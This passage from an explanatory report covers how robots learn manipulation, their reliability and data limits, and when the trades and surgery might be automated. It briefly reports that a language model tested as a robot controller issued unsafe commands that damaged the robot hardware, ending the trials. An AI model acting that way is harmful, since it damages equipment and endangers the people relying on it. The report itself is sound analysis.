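Permits added further delay. Federal rules expect a truck driver to set out warning devices on the road after a breakdown, which an empty cab can't do, so Aurora needed an exemption to use lights on the cab instead. The exemption that lets Zoox charge for rides caps it at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Companies have been cautious too, and Jacobs notes that truck manufacturers such as Paccar required Aurora to keep a human observer on board. But regulation can't be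 the main cause of the delay. Texas has long been permissive, and in November 2026 its register listed only 1,507 driverless vehicles for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The register doesn't show how many of them carry riders.

### Is driving a fair comparison?

Driverless cars may take longer to go from demonstration to wide use than household robots because their failures can kill strangers. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a little over a year later GM gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. A dishwashing robot that drops a plate does little harm, and it can stop whenever it meets a situation it can't handle, which a car on a freeway can't safely do. These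 reasons to expect faster adoption apply much less to a robot plumber, which can flood a house, and not at all to a robot surgeon.

Other differences make driving the easier job. A driver controls only steering and speed and tries to touch nothing, while a plumber has to grip, twist, cut and seal. Roads have painted lines, signs and traffic laws. Human drivers cover trillions of miles a year, and companies can record as many of them as they like, but nobody has comparable recordings of tradespeople working behind walls. Robotaxi companies could also add sensors to finished cars and start in the easiest neighborhoods. They began in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain.

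The trades and surgery will therefore probably take longer than driverless cars did, unless AI has improved enough to change the pace. It might have, since most of the history of driverless cars came before today's neural networks. Suppose a laboratory showed in 2027 a robot that could mend pipes in a mock-up house, a demonstration comparable to the 2007 race for driverless cars. At the pace of driverless cars, paid service would begin around 2040, and robots would do about one repair in 10,000 by 2046. If better AI halved both intervals, those dates would be about 2034 and 2037.

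## How far have general-purpose robots come, and what limits them?

The newest general-purpose robots depend on neural networks for nearly everything they do, which is the main reason to think they could spread faster than robotaxis did. In 2025 and 2026, robots folded laundry, packed phones and made espresso, sometimes for hours without help, but very few did so for paying customers.

### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

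Training usually starts with a person moving the robot's arms through a task many times by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares this to puppeteering because the trainer has to choose every motion.

The recordings then train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how the company Physical Intelligence builds one. It starts with a network of about 4 billion adjustable numbers that has already learned how words relate to pictures, and adds a smaller network that produces movements. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

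maximize the average of log P(next movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction)

P is the probability the model assigns to what the robot did next in the recording. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second. The model plans one second of movement, the robot carries out the first third to half of it, and the model plans again from new images.

A model that only imitates will copy both good and clumsy demonstrations. Physical Intelligence therefore labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any stretch in which the robot made a mistake. After training, an operator can ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels also let the company train on failed attempts that it would otherwise have to throw away.

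A computer can simulate a huge number of practice attempts in the time a real robot needs for one. According to Goldberg, training in simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but poorly for handling objects. Friction and contact depend on details too small to measure, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots also practice on the real task. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let a robot attempt a job repeatedly, with a person sometimes taking over to correct it, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain. If, to use invented numbers, it estimates 100 steps remaining on a shirt and 50 steps later estimates 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate.

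advantage = 100 − 50 − 30 = +20

The robot got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, an advantage of +20, so the movement is labeled "positive". If a sleeve had slipped and left 90 steps to go, the robot would have got only 10 steps closer, an advantage of −40, and the label would have been "negative". The robot's main model trains on movements with both labels, and at work it receives the "positive" label as part of its instructions.

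For longer jobs, Physical Intelligence adds a language model that breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller ones such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which shows the robot how to hold the handle. A person can give the smaller instructions instead of the language model. The company's staff did this to coach a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. The company can then use such coaching to train the language model to give the instructions without a person's help.

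### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar rooms

Amin and colleagues report that practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate on some of Physical Intelligence's hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. In the scored trials, a double espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as a spill. The robot had practiced this job on the same kind of machine.

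The company has also tested robots in rooms that were new to them. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests in three kitchens and three bedrooms in real homes, with results averaged over ten trials. The robot succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. A year later, Ai and colleagues tried four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, and gave the robot three to six instructions in a row. The newer model did much better than its two predecessors. However, tidying requires little precision, since a cup can go almost anywhere in a sink.

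*ViVa* (2026) provides a partial check from another group, which applied Physical Intelligence's practice method to a different base model. After two rounds of practice, the robot averaged a 63% success rate at folding shirts, packing boxes and organizing paper rolls. The group's own variation of the method averaged 80%. Each task's success rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests perhaps ten attempts per task, so the difference between the two methods could easily be luck. But both did better than robots that had only imitated people.

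The most impressive reliability figures come from the start-up Generalist, which announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. Generalist used only about an hour of data from the robot itself to get each result.

| Task | No pretraining | Previous model | GEN-1 | Longest run shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | Over 100 |

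Generalist gives no number of trials for these percentages, but it showed a robot packing blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would manage that about once in 70 million tries, so Generalist's robot must be much more reliable than 99% at this task. Its run of 86 folded T-shirts shows less, because a robot with a 97% success rate would still fold 86 in a row in about 7% of tries. All of these runs are weaker evidence if the company filmed several and published the longest.

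GEN-1 had trained on each of these tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that it fell short of 99% on some others it attempted. Generalist's 99% figure and Physical Intelligence's results in unfamiliar kitchens come from different robots doing different tasks, so together they don't show that a robot can work 99% of the time in an unfamiliar home.

### Language models at the controls

A general language model can also control a robot without any training on robot movements. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) that its Gemini 2.0 model could do this by writing code or following a few examples. In late 2026, several groups tested whether newer models could do better.

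Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, connected nine such models to a real two-armed robot with three cameras. The title refers to computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with enough data and computing power eventually beat specialized ones. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen, and putting three objects in a safe and closing it. Each model tried each task 20 times, with up to 40 actions per try. Partial progress earned credit, so each object in the safe was worth 25%.

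Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, just ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Even the best models usually completed only part of a task. The grading was lenient because robots kept credit for progress they later undid. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models tested. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, the robots stood one up six times and never both, though Leet and colleagues blame this partly on bottles placed too far from the arms.

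The record score reportedly doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once without exceeding 100%. It is still evidence of fast progress, since companies released all nine models within a few months and the stronger ones made far fewer wasted movements.

The fastest configuration, a version of Astra, was expensive to run. It completed about 54 subtasks an hour, such as placing one object in a safe, at $4.51 each, or roughly $245 an hour in computing charges. The cheapest configuration cost $0.38 per subtask but took more than four minutes on each. Argon was the slowest, and during its long pauses an arm sometimes overheated from working against gravity.

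Other tests of Astra gave very different results. In one described by Leet and colleagues, Astra beat all 40 published robot-control systems on 42 simulated tasks, but the researchers stopped their trials on real arms after 33 attempts because its unsafe commands had damaged the hardware. In another, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups when it could also write its own control programs, though the work took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Anthropic's models that found that performance depends strongly on how researchers connect the model to the robot. A single success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well Astra controls robots.

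### Two hundred steps

Many tasks in these tests take a few minutes, while a repair can take hours. Suppose a repair has 200 steps and any failed step ruins it. If the robot succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it finishes the repair with probability p²⁰⁰.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

So 99% per step, which sounds excellent, means that about seven jobs in eight fail. But this sum is too harsh on robots that can notice a mistake and try again. If only a share u of failures is unrecoverable, and the robot retries after all the others, its chance of getting through a step is

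p / (p + (1 − p) × u)

A robot that succeeds on 99% of its attempts at each step has a 13% chance of finishing all 200 steps if it can't recover from any failure, and an 82% chance if it can recover from nine failures in ten. Recovering from nine mistakes out of ten is about as good as making a tenth as many. Even a robot that fails 10% of its attempts would finish 80% of its jobs if only one failure in a hundred were unrecoverable, though it would need about 22 extra attempts per job.

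The tests produced both recoverable and irreversible failures. When a washer slipped, Generalist's robot put it down and picked it up again, or used its other hand. Leet and colleagues found that the stronger language models could usually work out how to recover, and that their low scores came mostly from irreversible errors, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut too early or squeezing a pen lid so it shot out of reach. A plumbing robot could likewise pick up a dropped wrench, but if it cracked a pipe inside a wall, it would create more repair work.

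Real failures also cluster. If a few awkward houses cause most of them, the robot will finish more jobs overall than the calculation suggests, but it will fail in those houses nearly every time.

In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) thinks that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each additional nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). For a 200-step job to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.9995% of the time if the robot can't recover from mistakes. Generalist's much faster rise, from an average of 64% to 99% in five months, isn't directly comparable, because Brooks's ten years include cutting the price and finding out where the robot fails, which a company can't do in its own laboratory. Brooks bases his rule on several decades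 of building and selling robots, but he has not published a count of the cases behind it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks the main obstacle is data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest reported set of robot data collected by remote control held about one year's worth. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as ChatGPT. According to The Robot Report, he contrasted this with the expectations of Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who believe that training humanoids the way chatbots are trained will let them perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

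The 100,000-year figure is a vivid comparison, but it is a poor forecast because nobody expects the rate of data collection to stay constant. Generalist reported more than half a million hours of data by April 2026, or about 57 years. If the largest collection doubled every year from there, it would reach 100,000 years in about eleven years. It would take a little over three years if it grew tenfold every year. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would record 10,000 years of experience a year.

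Generalist also collected data from people who wore cheap recording devices during ordinary activities, a source that Goldberg did not discuss. The company trained its base model on these recordings alone, without any robot data. Other firms are now paying for similar material. The Economist's 2026 briefing on robots, which the Hindustan Times republished, describes a San Francisco start-up called Asimov that sends customers a human cleaner covered in sensors. The first three hours are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour.

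A robot may not need 100,000 years of data. Vision-language-action models start from networks that have learned from the internet what a fridge is and why someone would open it, so they mainly need to learn movement. Nobody knows how many years of data that requires.

The variety of robot data may matter more than the total amount. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages, but almost none of it would help a robot fix a sink. He recommends combining AI with traditional engineering to get robots into narrow paid jobs, then using the data from those jobs to teach related skills. Ambi works this way, so he has a commercial reason to favor the approach, just as Generalist has one to favor its wearable devices. He repeated the data-gap argument in Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data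 Gap*, three months before Generalist's announcement.

### Hands and touch

The Economist's briefing claims that the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the money investors are spending on training humanoids will not make them dexterous, and he expects deployable humanoid hands to stay "pathetic" beyond 2036.

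Part of the disagreement is about what dexterity means, since a hand can have quick, strong, flexible fingers and still feel very little. According to the same briefing, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, thinks robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a grain of sand by touch. Brooks is also referring to hands on robots that companies can sell, while the briefing describes the best hands anywhere.

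Brooks argues that video alone can't teach dexterity. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and he thinks robotics is mostly about deciding which forces to apply and when. In one test by Leet and colleagues, for example, a gripper pinching the thin wall of a bowl gave the same reading as when it had closed on nothing, whereas a person would have felt the bowl at once. The stronger models learned to check their grip by lifting the bowl and looking, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding.

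Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest version of Brooks's view. Its robots fold laundry, peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine using simple two-jaw grippers and a model whose only information about the world comes from cameras and joint positions. Either these jobs need less touch than Brooks supposes, or the robots make up for its absence with vision. His argument is stronger for work where the point of contact is hidden, such as starting a thread on a fitting behind a pipe. The robots also learned partly from recorded robot movements, which contain more information about contact than video does.

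### Falls, wear, batteries and people nearby

Simulation has made robots athletic, but Jim Fan of Nvidia compares them to blind gymnasts. They can perform a practiced routine well but fall over when they meet a kerb or a small child. Companies can add random obstacles to the simulation, but only ones they have thought of. According to TechRadar's *Robots in 2026*, many companies are considering wheels instead of legs, and the two-meter robot made by Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, already has a wheeled base. Wheels prevent many falls but make stairs a problem.

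Parts also wear out. Wires eventually break from repeated bending, and Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, eight hours a day, five days a week, that is about 694 working days, or a little under three years. Dust, grease and rain would probably shorten this.

Bain found that most current humanoids run for about two hours. A bigger battery gives a longer shift, but moving its extra weight uses up part of the gain. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists a four-hour version of Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit among the products that could widen its market, along with the ability to plug itself in.

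A robot strong enough for heavy work is also strong enough to hurt someone. Many factories can keep such a robot behind a fence, but a household robot has to work around people. Agility Robotics (2026) describes working close to people as a goal of its newest model, Digit 5, although earlier models had been in commercial use for years. An industry association is drafting a safety standard for robots that work outside fences.

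### Who is paying for them?

Humanoid robots are getting much cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to about $23,000. Most buyers don't use them for ordinary work. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that entertainers, laboratories and data collectors accounted for more than 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026. Counterpoint had earlier projected that factories and warehouses would account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027, and their share would have to rise very quickly for that to happen.

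Agility has disclosed more than most of its rivals because it had to publish accounts before its planned stock-market listing. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Agility's Digit robots had worked more than 65,000 hours in total, about what 33 full-time employees work in a year. Crowe reports that they had been deployed at nine customer sites, but Robotics 247's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities, which could include some where the robots are not yet working.

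Agility also claims more than $300 million in orders. GeekWire found in the fine print that this comes from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. The company hopes to have about 800 of the new robots in place in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Bank of America expects the whole industry to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 alone, so either Agility expects a tiny share of the market or the bank is too optimistic.

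Renting a Digit robot for five years costs about $535,000, including setup. That is about $54 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, like a full-time employee, and about $18 an hour if it works 6,000. The robot competes with warehouse workers on price only if it works several shifts a day, which is why battery life and reliability matter so much.

Some robots that appear to work alone have a person controlling them remotely. TechRadar describes a video in which Tesla's Optimus, which had been serving drinks at an event, reaches up as if to remove headphones and then topples over. The obvious explanation is that a remote operator had taken off a headset. Early reports on 1X's Neo also suggested that it relied heavily on remote control, though 1X has been open about this.

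Some delivery companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to remotely oversee small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles. A similar arrangement could make household robots affordable before their software is ready, though a person in another country would still be doing the work. Remote operation also helps show whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its software. If a skilled person can repair a pipe through a robot's arms and cameras, the hardware is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. Otherwise, the robot needs a better body before better software will help.

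### Moravec's paradox

Robots can do backflips but struggle to tie a tie. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed a similar pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. Some tasks that people find hard, such as playing chess, are fairly easy for machines, while some tasks that a toddler does without thinking, such as picking up a toy from a cluttered floor, are very hard. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless even though they are complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we aren't very good at it.

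The paradox is a useful warning against judging a robot by how impressive the same feat would be in a person. A person who can do a backflip can certainly carry a tray across a kitchen, but a robot that can do a backflip may not be able to. The paradox is also a reason to expect AI to do much of a manager's paperwork before it does a plumber's repairs, which fits Simon's 1960 view that people would keep their advantage in work that uses their senses and hands.

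Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, doesn't show whether the gap between automating paperwork and automating plumbing will last five years or fifty. It also doesn't hold for all perception and movement, since recognizing faces and transcribing speech come easily to people and computers now do both well. Computers improved at these tasks once companies had enormous numbers of labeled photographs and recordings to train them on. If robots are clumsy mainly because of a shortage of data, they could improve similarly at folding, gripping and fitting within a decade or so. If the main reason is that they lack a sense of touch, more hours of video will help much less, and engineers will have to invent better robot hands.

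## Why are plumbing, electrical and building work hard to automate?

Plumbers, electricians and builders work with their hands in cramped and unfamiliar places, often touching things they can't see, and today's robots are weakest at this kind of work. Some parts of the trades are much easier to automate, though. Tradespeople also spend time on paperwork, and many work on new buildings, which are far more orderly than old houses.

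### A dead outlet

Suppose half the outlets in the living room of a 1950s house stop working. An electrician books a visit and gives a rough price, then tests the outlets one by one with a multimeter, which measures voltage and resistance. The electrician moves a bookcase, cuts into the wall and finds a burned connection in old, brittle wiring. The electrician has to decide whether to mend the joint or replace the whole run of cable, and the owner has to agree to a higher bill.

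| Part of the visit | Who or what can do it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Booking, quote, invoice | Software, with little help |
| Diagnosis | Software suggests causes, and the electrician takes the measurements |
| Reaching the fault | The electrician (robots in trials drill ceilings, but in new buildings) |
| Mending old wiring | The electrician |
| Testing the repair | Instruments measure, but the electrician connects them and decides what to test |
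| Following the electrical code | Software finds the rule, and the electrician applies it and answers for the work |
| Closing the wall | The electrician or a plasterer (robots finish large new walls) |
| Explaining the bill | Software can draft a message, but the electrician is the one in the room |

Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, separates the office work in a leak repair from the physical work. AI can answer the customer, suggest causes, prepare the quote and book the visit, but it can't enter an unfamiliar building, reach a damaged pipe and complete a safe repair. The office work is still worth automating because, if it takes one hour of a four-hour job and software does all of it, a plumber can do four repairs in the time three used to take.

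Automating the physical steps one at a time would save much less labor than automating them all together. A robot that could only mend a faulty wiring joint would need an electrician to find the joint and open the wall. If the electrician then had to wait in the house while the robot worked, the robot would save hardly any labor.

Sometimes engineers can remove the difficult step instead of building a machine to do it. Since the 1970s, contractors have repaired sewer pipes without digging up the street by pulling a resin-soaked lining through them and letting it harden. A remote-controlled cutter then reopens the side connections from inside the pipe. This is probably a better model for early robot plumbing than a humanoid robot using a plumber's tools, although it works only where there is a clear route to the damage through the pipe.

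### Old houses, new buildings and factories

According to *Electricians*, a job profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an existing one, because the wiring is easier to reach during construction. A new building also has an up-to-date digital plan, while an old building's plan may be missing, or out of date because several owners have altered the wiring.

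Factories are easier still to automate, because each wall reaches the machine in the same position. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*, most construction automation is in off-site plants that make walls, floors and beams. Swedish factories already produce most of the country's new detached houses.

Making buildings in factories is also a risky business. Katerra, an American company that raised about $2 billion to make parts of apartment buildings in its own factories, filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. It had suffered cost overruns and the collapse of one of its lenders, so its failure is only weak evidence about what machines can do, but it shows that a builder with modern factories and plenty of money can still lose to ordinary contractors.

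Designing new homes for robots would make repairs easier to automate only slowly, because the United States has nearly 150 million homes and adds about 1.5 million a year. If every home built from 2027 onward were designed so that a simple robot could reach its pipes and wires, only about one home in eight would have that design by the end of 2040.

### Robots that do one job

Companies have sold or tested single-purpose robots for most of the repetitive jobs on a building site. The speeds below are the companies' own claims and probably reflect good conditions.

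| Work | Robot | Claimed performance | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricklaying | SAM100, from Construction Robotics | 800–1,200 bricks a day, against 300–500 for a mason | Corners, tidying the mortar |
| Block walls | Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR | Walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days (2018) | Foundations, roof, pipes, wiring |
| Drywall finishing | Canvas | About two days instead of five to seven | Hanging the boards |
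| Marking the layout on floors | SitePrint, from HP | Up to ten times as fast as by hand | Preparing the digital plan |
| Drilling concrete floors | A robot from DeWalt and August Robotics | Up to ten times as fast, with over 90,000 holes drilled in data centers | Fitting what goes in the holes |
| Tying rebar, the steel bars inside concrete | TyBot, from Advanced Construction Robotics | Over 1,000 ties an hour | Placing the bars, in most cases |

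Prices are hard to compare. SAM100 cost about $500,000 when it went on sale, but several of the other companies rent out their robots or charge for the finished work.

Few of these robots are in wide use. McKinsey describes the robots for tying rebar and drilling ceilings as pilots that have not reached large-scale deployment. Driverless pavers and rollers are more widely used, probably because a roller follows a known route over flat ground and does not have to pick anything up.

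During Japan's construction boom in the 1980s, large contractors were short of workers and developed more than a hundred kinds of construction robot, for jobs such as spraying fireproofing and finishing concrete floors. Most never got beyond trials, and the contractors lost interest when the boom ended. Single-purpose construction robots have therefore rarely come into wide use, even when a labor shortage gave companies a good reason to buy them.

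### Why bricklayers kept their jobs

Bricklaying looks like an easy job to automate, because a mason repeats the same movement hundreds of times a day. SAM100 laid bricks about 2.5 times as fast as a person, taking the middle of each range in the table. But laying bricks along a straight wall is only part of a crew's work. If it takes up a share f of the crew's time, and a machine does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

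overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If straight runs take half the crew's time (an invented figure) and a robot lays them 2.5 times as fast, the wall goes up 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.5) = 1.43 times as fast. If setting up and moving the robot takes another tenth of the original time, that falls to 1.25 times. Even a robot that laid bricks instantly would at most double the crew's speed, because people would still have to put up the scaffolding, build the corners and work around the windows.

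Mortar is hard for robots to handle because it stiffens as it dries and behaves differently on hot and damp days. Masons adjust to this by feel. The bricklaying robot Hadrian X uses glue instead, but the builder then has to accept a different kind of wall. Many American builders avoid bricklaying altogether by covering houses in vinyl or fiber-cement siding, which has probably taken more work from bricklayers than robots have.

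Construction Robotics also sells the MULE, a lifting arm that carries the weight of a heavy block while the mason does the skilled work of guiding it into place. BLS projections are consistent with this division of labor. They show the number of brickmasons and blockmasons rising slightly, from 62,400 in 2025 to 63,100 in 2035, while the number of helpers who assist masons and tile setters falls by 11.7%. Lifting machines could cause that drop, but so could a shift toward prefabricated wall panels.

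### McKinsey's decade

A general-purpose robot could avoid some of these problems by doing the corners and the carrying as well as the straight runs. But McKinsey thinks large-scale use of humanoids in construction "may be a decade away", mostly because of conditions on the sites. Each project is different, the layout changes daily, people and machines move around, and network connections are often poor. Robots also still need to get better at climbing ladders and using small tools.

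McKinsey expects humanoids to do simple jobs in the next few years, such as preparing a carpenter's tools, unloading trucks and painting walls. It puts pulling wires and installing pipes in tight spaces ten or more years away. Even then, it expects a person to oversee the robots and solve the harder problems "for the foreseeable future". It gives no date for a robot that does a plumber's whole job.

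McKinsey sells advice to construction companies and tells them to start preparing now, so it has little reason to exaggerate the wait. It also writes "may be" without giving a probability. Still, its caution about building sites fits the record of the single-purpose robots.

McKinsey also acknowledges that recent advances could bring the date forward. Single-purpose robots mostly needed engineers to program or design them for one job, while newer robots learn from examples. Once one robot has learned to pull cable, the company can copy the skill to all its other robots, whereas each new apprentice electrician starts from the beginning and typically trains for four or five years, with 2,000 hours of paid work a year.

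Robots need far more practice than people do, and they still struggle particularly with long jobs. Nordqvist reports that the best system completed 89.4% of short handling tasks in one simulated test, but the winning team in another completed only 12.4% of full household tasks, which involve many steps.

Data centers may speed up automation of the trades more than any single technical advance. They are huge, new and repetitive, and their owners have money and want them built quickly. DeWalt's drilling robot shows how this market could pay for robots that would be impractical in a bathroom. But drilling 90,000 holes in flat concrete does little to prepare a robot for work in old houses.

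### What the official figures measure

The most common evidence that the trades are safe from automation is a low exposure score. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics rated 831 occupations by their exposure to AI. It rated 213 as low and 206 each as moderate, high and very high, according to Infobae's *La IA no afecta por igual a todos los trabajos* (2026). The low group includes firefighters, dental hygienists and cleaners.

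Other measures of exposure to AI also put the building trades near the bottom. Nordqvist cites a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found strong agreement among seven measures that plumbers have minimal exposure. According to Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers*, electricians' and plumbers' jobs appear well placed to withstand disruption from AI. *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), from the National Association of Home Builders, limits its conclusion to AI "in its current form".

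That limit matters because the official categories mostly measure language models. Three of their five sources rate what AI could do in theory, based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier. The other two track how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, neither of which can do physical work. The Bureau also ranks occupations against each other, so "low" means lower than most other jobs, however capable AI becomes.

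A score can change quickly when the technology does. The four-hour leak repair scores about 19% today. If a robot could at least halve the time needed for two of its three hours of physical work, and the index counted robots, the score would jump to about 69% even though the job was the same. Today's 19% is therefore almost no help in predicting the score in 2040. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking became outdated for a similar reason.

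A related weakness of the job projections is that they can change a good deal in one year. BLS expects the number of plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters to grow 6.8%, from 510,600 in 2025 to 545,200 in 2035, but its previous edition put plumbers' growth at about 4%. It expects the number of electricians to grow 9.2% over the same period, from 821,000 to 896,900. AI is one reason to expect more electricians, because data centers need power and have to be connected to the grid.

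BLS adjusts its projections for new technology only when the evidence is convincing. This is sensible over ten years, but it means the figures don't show what would happen if a useful robot electrician went on sale in 2032.

Employment in the trades has also fallen, but robots caused almost none of the decline. WRE News' *More White-Collar Jobs in Construction Industry Than Trades Work* (2026) reports that the number of American construction tradespeople fell 16%, from 8.5 million in 2006 to 7.1 million in 2024.

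### Licenses, codes, small firms and shortages

Licensing slows robots that work alone much more than robots that work with a tradesperson. Most US states license electricians and plumbers, and no state has an obvious way to license a machine. But apprentices already do electrical work under someone else's license. A state could treat a robot like an apprentice or a power tool, and licensing would then hardly delay it.

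Building codes both hinder and help automation. State and local rules differ, which makes it harder to sell the same factory-built bathroom or wiring system everywhere, and old houses contain work that was legal when installed but would not be today. But the National Electrical Code gives engineers a written standard to program against, and on jobs that need a permit, an inspector checks the result whoever did the work. Driverless car companies, by contrast, had to help invent their own tests. Codes probably slow prefabrication more than they slow robots.

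Small firms slow the adoption of robots. About two-thirds of electricians work for electrical and wiring contractors, many of them small, and another 7% are self-employed. A contractor with five electricians can't easily keep an expensive robot busy, fix it when it breaks or survive a lawsuit if it starts a fire. Renting the robot would help with the first two problems.

Labor shortages speed adoption, and employers report a severe shortage. According to Design and Build with Metal's *Contractors Add 22,000 Jobs in August; Unemployment Hits Record Low* (2026), construction unemployment fell to 3.1% in August 2026, and contractors blamed their unfilled jobs on data center demand and a crackdown on immigration. A report from a coalition that includes Ford, Google and the toolmaker Black & Decker, covered by Boston 25 News, found that formal training meets only 55% of the need for new skilled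 workers. About 24% of skilled workers are 55 or older, and only 11% are under 25.

Employers have an interest in describing a shortage, since it supports their case for publicly funded training. The evidence from pay is more mixed. NAHB (2026) reports that residential building workers' wages fell by 2.4% after inflation in the year to June 2026, which is surprising if builders are short of workers. The shortage is probably worst on data centers and other large projects, while homebuilding is weak. If so, the pressure to buy robots is stronger on large sites, where robots are easiest to use, than in old houses, where they are hardest to use.

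High turnover would also make robots easier to introduce. BLS expects about 72,700 openings for electricians each year but only about 7,600 new jobs, so nearly nine in ten openings come from people leaving the trade. Contractors could bring in robots for years without firing anyone, which may be why industry leaders sound relaxed. In *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026), Mary Culler of Ford Philanthropy concedes the title's point but still expects many trades to require a human.

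### Could it happen before 2040?

The main argument for a date before 2040 is that robots are learning quickly. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that a machine could wire a new home by 2040, and traders on Manifold have put the chance of a complete robot plumber before then at 65%. Robots now do handling tasks that they failed at a few years ago, and data centers give companies a reason to pay for construction robots before they are good enough for homes. AI can also improve a lot in thirteen years, since the best language models of 2013 could barely write a coherent paragraph.

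No robot has an established record of repairing pipes or wiring in ordinary occupied homes. Driverless cars took 13 years to get from a convincing mock-up to a small paid service, and the trades do not yet have a convincing mock-up. Single-purpose construction robots have existed since the 1980s but have not displaced any major trade. Most homes that will be standing in 2040 have already been built, and their pipes and wires will be behind the same walls as today.

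Robots will probably drill, pull cable and carry materials routinely on large new sites before 2040, with tradespeople in charge. A robot that can do most repairs in a typical old house by then is possible but less likely than not, so Manifold's 65% looks too high. Robots are very unlikely to make most repair visits on their own by 2040, because companies would also have to build them in huge numbers and win over regulators, insurers and homeowners. The best reason to move these estimates earlier would be a robot that, by about 2030, could finish dozens of varied repairs in unfamiliar old houses without human control, with its failures published too.

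## When could machines perform medical procedures on their own?

The boldest forecast about surgery comes from Musk, who said on the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be better than the best human surgeons in three years. He added that there would probably be more of these robots than surgeons on Earth, and Fortune reported this second prediction as being for 2030.

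The world has more than a million surgeons. If shipments of humanoid robots grow at a steady rate between Bank of America's forecasts for 2026 and 2030, the whole industry will have shipped about 590,000 by January 2029. Even if every one were an Optimus that could perform surgery, there would be fewer robots than surgeons.

In The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called Musk's claim "not credible". He argued that human bodies vary too much for accurate programming, and that researchers would need years to compare the results of robots and surgeons. He also said that robots still couldn't drive taxis safely through city streets, which was out of date because Waymo was already giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. The programming argument applies better to older robots than to ones that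 learn from recorded operations. Caplan is on much firmer ground about the years needed to compare results, because better software doesn't shorten the time patients take to recover.

### Levels of autonomy

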